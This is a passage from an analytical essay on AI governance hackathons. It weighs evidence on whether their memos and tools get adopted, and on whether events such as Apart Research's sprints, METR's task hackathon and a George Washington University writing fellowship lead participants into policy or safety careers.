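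Software is more likely to stay in use after its makers stop working on it. In *One-off Events?*, Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022) traced the code from 22,183 hackathon projects and looked for exact copies of the files elsewhere. Only about 9% of the code files dated from the event, because teams mostly build on existing code. Other projects, mostly small ones, later reused around a third of those new files. In surveys, the creators had usually done little to encourage reuse, often didn't know whether it was happening, and had little intention of continuing their projects. Projects with more members, more technologies or an open-source licence were more likely to have their code reused.

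The part about people probably applies to memos too, since policy teams, like programmers, have jobs and courses that compete for their time. The reuse rate doesn't, because a stranger can use a good file without ever meeting its author, while a memo usually needs someone to argue for it, answer objections and update it when the politics change. Reuse of a memo is also harder to detect, because an aide can take one good idea from it without copying a sentence. A search for exact copies would therefore miss the reuse that matters most. Technical governance tools are closer to ordinary software, and their authors can at least make reuse possible by adding a licence and clear instructions.

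*How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020) recommends planning for continuation before the event. It advises organisers to decide what kind of result they want to sustain, involve outside partners who can introduce teams to the right people, and afterwards find and support the few participants who still want to work on it. For a policy event, the partner might be an official who agrees beforehand to meet the winners for half an hour.

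Apart lets selected teams develop a weekend research project in a follow-on programme, as Li Chen and Kim did with their watermark, and aim for a paper at an academic workshop. Workshops suit pilot studies well because they have deadlines and reviewers and accept unfinished work. Memos have no equally obvious destination, but a slower sprint such as FAS's comes closest, and a hackathon could send its two or three best teams there.

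Governments have used short events most visibly when they set the problems themselves. In the UK, Imperial College London's *Imperial and civil servants join forces on AI for government challenges* describes a three-day hackathon where over 200 civil servants, students and company staff worked on eight departmental problems, such as handling handwritten letters. Jade Leung, the Prime Minister's AI adviser, helped judge an AI hackathon reported in Imperial College London's *Prime Minister’s AI Advisor and Parliamentary Secretary for the Cabinet Office*. Three teams, including one that had built a chatbot to direct patients to the right care, won the chance to present their work to others in the Prime Minister's office. Presenting there doesn't mean the government will adopt a team's work, but it lets the team show it to people who can act on it.

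The best evidence of use comes from a much longer process, the British Civil Service AI and Data Challenge. Civil servants submitted 252 ideas in one round, according to Global Government Forum's *Semi-finalists named in Civil Service AI & Data Challenge*. Senior data officials reviewed the ideas, workshops then helped the most promising teams, and 57 submissions reached the judges. The winner of a later call was to get £50,000 in technical support. The government's announcement of that call, *Civil servants pitch AI fixes for public services in Dragons’ Den-style challenge*, reports that earlier winners' tool for mapping peatland from aerial images is now in use across England.

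Those winners already worked for the government, and they proposed a tool, which a department can often adopt on its own authority. A new rule for AI companies may need a consultation and an act of parliament, and the companies' lawyers may contest it.

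## Do the events train and recruit people for governance work?

If governments rarely adopt what teams write, the better argument for hackathons may be that they help the people who take part. A few participants have found jobs through them, and many say a weekend event made them more interested in the field. But nearly all the known jobs are in technical research, and no organiser seems to have shown that an event led someone into governance work who wouldn't have entered it anyway.

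Supporters often fail to separate four claims: that participants learn, that they find out whether the work suits them, that employers find talent, and that careers change. Learning is the easiest to check, because experts could mark one memo from before the event and one from after it without knowing which was which. Organisers would have to ask people who later took policy jobs whether the work resembled the event to show that a weekend is a good test of fit. They would have to compare judges' scores with later job performance to show that the events identify talent. To show that the events change careers, they would have to compare participants with similar people who didn't take part.

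### Trying the work out

The Swift Centre's organiser also leads groups on BlueDot Impact's AI courses, and says the participants' biggest problem is what to do when the course ends. Some already have long experience in fields such as diplomacy or defence policy. The organiser is reluctant to send them on another course and often suggests that they start a newsletter. The Centre tried to offer them something closer to the job with its memo competition.

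A weekend event makes it even easier for people to test whether the work suits them, since nobody has to quit a job or move to another city. Those who learn that they hate writing briefs also benefit, though placement figures don't measure that.

A hackathon tests only part of governance work. It rewards people who write fast, choose a manageable question and present well. A policy official may spend months waiting for other departments' comments, or give up a favourite paragraph to save the rest of a bill, so someone who wins a hackathon could still be unhappy working in a ministry. Berkeley AI Safety Initiative made finalists work on the same brief for several more weeks, which takes some persistence, but they still didn't have to negotiate with anyone.

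A semester should be a better test, and a student group at George Washington University tried one in spring 2026. Its AI Policy Accelerator ran a writing fellowship with eight weekly 90-minute workshops and a final presentation. Fellows chose a topic, researched it between workshops and brought drafts for the others to criticise. The goal was a memo good enough for a think tank to publish.

Twelve students joined the fellowship and five finished, while a sixth planned to finish over the summer. Fellows often missed workshops or came without having done the work, and several rushed their memos at the end. The founder was "underwhelmed", thought some fellows could have written better memos, and wasn't sure the fellowship had been worth anyone's time. The founder would now run a reading group instead and help with memos only when members want to write one.

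Five out of 12 is 42%, close to the 39% of sign-ups who submitted something at AI x Democracy. Twelve people are too few for a firm comparison, but the extra weeks clearly didn't stop people from dropping out, which fits Apart's advice against long events. The Federation of American Scientists pays its authors, which may partly explain why its slower sprints produce finished memos.

The same group's exit survey shows why self-reported learning is weak evidence. Respondents gave an average of 8.3 out of 10 when asked whether the group had helped them learn more about AI policy. But the founder doubted that most members could accurately explain what a token is, or a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. Both may be right, because a student can learn a lot about legislation without learning how the technology works, but the survey alone would not have revealed that gap.

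### What a fast-track offers

Recruitment is more explicit at Apart's events. *The Technical AI Governance Challenge* offered its top teams three fast-tracks. One was for a job at Lucid Computing, a start-up that works on verifying how AI chips are used. The others were for a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and for Apart's own fellowship. Each fast-track included at least one interview but did not guarantee a position.

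Apart plans something similar for 11–13 December 2026, at a weekend event on distinguishing AI agents that act alone from those that people are steering. Apart Research's *Agent Attribution Hackathon* (2026) promises top teams interviews or fellowship conversations with Apart and its partner Abarian, an AI security lab, and links to a vacancy at Apart for a cyber threat researcher. The sign-up form includes questions about people's current jobs and whether they are open to new roles.

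Neither Apart nor its partners appear to have published how many people got a job or fellowship through these offers. The watermark team's place in an Apart programme is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

The best-documented case of recruitment is an earlier, technical hackathon that Apart ran in March 2024 with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR needed tasks for these tests. According to Apart Research's *Research and talent acceleration*, 168 participants produced 230 ideas for tasks, 108 detailed specifications and 28 working versions. Ten participants who had helped build working tasks became Apart fellows. Six months later, six were moving into AI safety from careers in technology and cybersecurity, and the other four were still studying.

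METR also hired one participant, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics. Apart Research says this was "largely because of our event". That is plausible because the hackathon was close to a job trial, where METR could see people do the work it needed and had less to guess from a CV.

A think tank could copy this at a policy event by setting the type of brief its staff write and then interviewing the best authors. This would be harder for a government department, which usually has to fill posts through open competition, so a winner would still have to apply like everyone else. This seriously limits fast-tracks for governance, since many of the most influential jobs are in government.

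### One fellow for every 87 participants

Apart now reports more than 100 fellows, or about one for every 87 sprint participants. At the METR event, the ratio was about one in 17. The overall ratio has changed too much for these figures to represent odds of success.

| Date | Sprint participants | Fellows | Participants per fellow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2023 | 1,248 | 24 | 52 | Apart Research, funding appeal |
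| Mid-2025 | 3,500+ | 105 | 33 | Apart Research, funding appeal |
| November 2025 | 5,000+ | 105 | 48 | *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI* |
| October 2026 | 8,700+ | 100+ | 87 | Apart Research, current totals |

The ratio of fellows to participants depends heavily on Apart's budget. In November 2025, Apart said that supporting a fellow cost about $5,000 and that it couldn't take all its qualified applicants. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, the hackathons grew quickly while the reported number of fellows hardly changed, perhaps partly because Apart now rounds it. Participants are unlikely to have become much less able over that period.

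The participant total may also count the same person several times. One fellow quoted in *Research and talent acceleration* had entered "a few" hackathons, which led them to apply to LASR Labs, a separate research programme in London. The fellowship count leaves out hackathon successes such as a place at LASR. It may also include fellows who came to Apart by another route, which would make the hackathons look more productive than they were.

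The bigger problem for governance is that Apart's job placements are poor evidence that a weekend of memo-writing leads to a policy job. Apart reported 30 placements at more than 20 organisations by November 2025. Its reply in a 2025 forum thread, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, names many of the employers, including METR, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several start-ups, but no government department, parliament or policy think tank. The list is incomplete, and Apart admits that it tracked little about participants at its local sites, so it may have missed some moves into policy. But the list fits well with Apart's stated purpose of turning technical people into AI safety researchers.

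In the same thread, Apart said that anecdotes mattered more in funding applications than it had expected, and that it had used too few. This gives organisers a reason to collect their best stories, but a funder would learn more from a short survey of all attendees.

### Would they have got there anyway?

People who spend a free weekend on AI policy are already interested in it. Some would have entered the field without the event, so their later careers can't show how much difference it made.

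In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes, including Apart, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims about outcomes. Thomas-Walters also points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't have got there otherwise and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good.

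At MATS, a research fellowship in the audit, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. The argument applies even more strongly to hackathons, where few participants are paid unless they win.

Surveys can't settle whether these events train and recruit people for governance work, but some survey questions are more informative than others. In late 2024, Apart's participants rated their likelihood of recommending its hackathons at an average of 8.9 out of 10, but rated the effect on their decision to pursue a career in AI safety at only 5.7. The lower score is more believable than the testimonials because it includes people who enjoyed the weekend but got little else from it. In an earlier survey, participants reported moving 9.15 percentage points towards working on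 AI safety. That is a modest change, and Apart doesn't appear to have checked whether it lasted.

*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports more dramatic results from the Global South hackathon's Bogotá site, where 14 of the 16 people who answered the survey were trying to move into AI safety. The organiser rightly advises taking this "with a pinch of salt". Seventeen of the 33 attendees didn't answer, and if none of them was trying to move, the share falls from 88% to 42%. The organiser had also favoured applicants who were already engaged with AI safety, though few had published anything in the field. "Trying to move" is also a loose description that can cover anything from reading job adverts to resigning.

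A better test, which Thomas-Walters proposes, would follow up after about 18 months and compare applicants just above a programme's cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should start out similar because selectors can't rank people that finely. In one set of ratings of 60 junior researchers, a senior researcher initially rated the two who later did best "somewhat above average" and "below average". The study could use public career profiles to see who now works in the field, so it wouldn't depend on survey replies. Organisers would still need consent or another lawful basis for using the application data.

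Bogotá, which accepted about 60 of its 179 applicants, could have supplied such a comparison, but one site is far too small. Suppose that 10% of applicants just below the cutoff enter the field anyway, and that attending doubles this to 20%. A study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so organisers would have to pool many events. Online hackathons that accept everyone have no rejected applicants to study. Their organisers could compare teams that just won a fast-track with teams that just missed one, but this would measure the value of the interview rather than the weekend.

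Several commenters on the audit doubted that a study of borderline applicants would capture most of a programme's value if that value came from two or three exceptional people. Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people are also the most likely to succeed without help. Another commenter noted that a programme can save employers time by screening candidates, even if all the candidates would have entered the field anyway. Thomas-Walters accepted this and suggested asking hiring managers what the same search would have cost them. For hackathons with fast-tracks, this saving may be the most realistic benefit to measure, because it needs only a few short conversations with employers.

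### Careers that take a decade

The founder of the George Washington group had a different worry, that most of today's students will reach senior government posts too late to influence the most important decisions. A government career can take a decade or more to build, and the founder suspects that superintelligent AI may be only two or three years away. The founder answered that the forecast could be wrong, and that a few people in the right posts can make a difference.

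Some useful jobs take less than ten years to reach. Three of the group's members said in the exit survey that they had already found roles in technology policy or at think tanks, and three more had applied and were waiting. The founder was fairly confident that at least three members were on a path they wouldn't otherwise have taken, but admitted that this was hard to prove. This is more direct evidence of policy careers than any hackathon has published, but it comes from a semester of talks, site visits and a student conference as well as the writing fellowship.

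If time is short, organisers who care most about careers, as those at Tufts do, would probably achieve more by recruiting people who are already close to the decisions. A lawyer or diplomat who learns enough about AI in a weekend to change what they work on can use it in their current job right away, while a second-year student first has to finish a degree and find a job.
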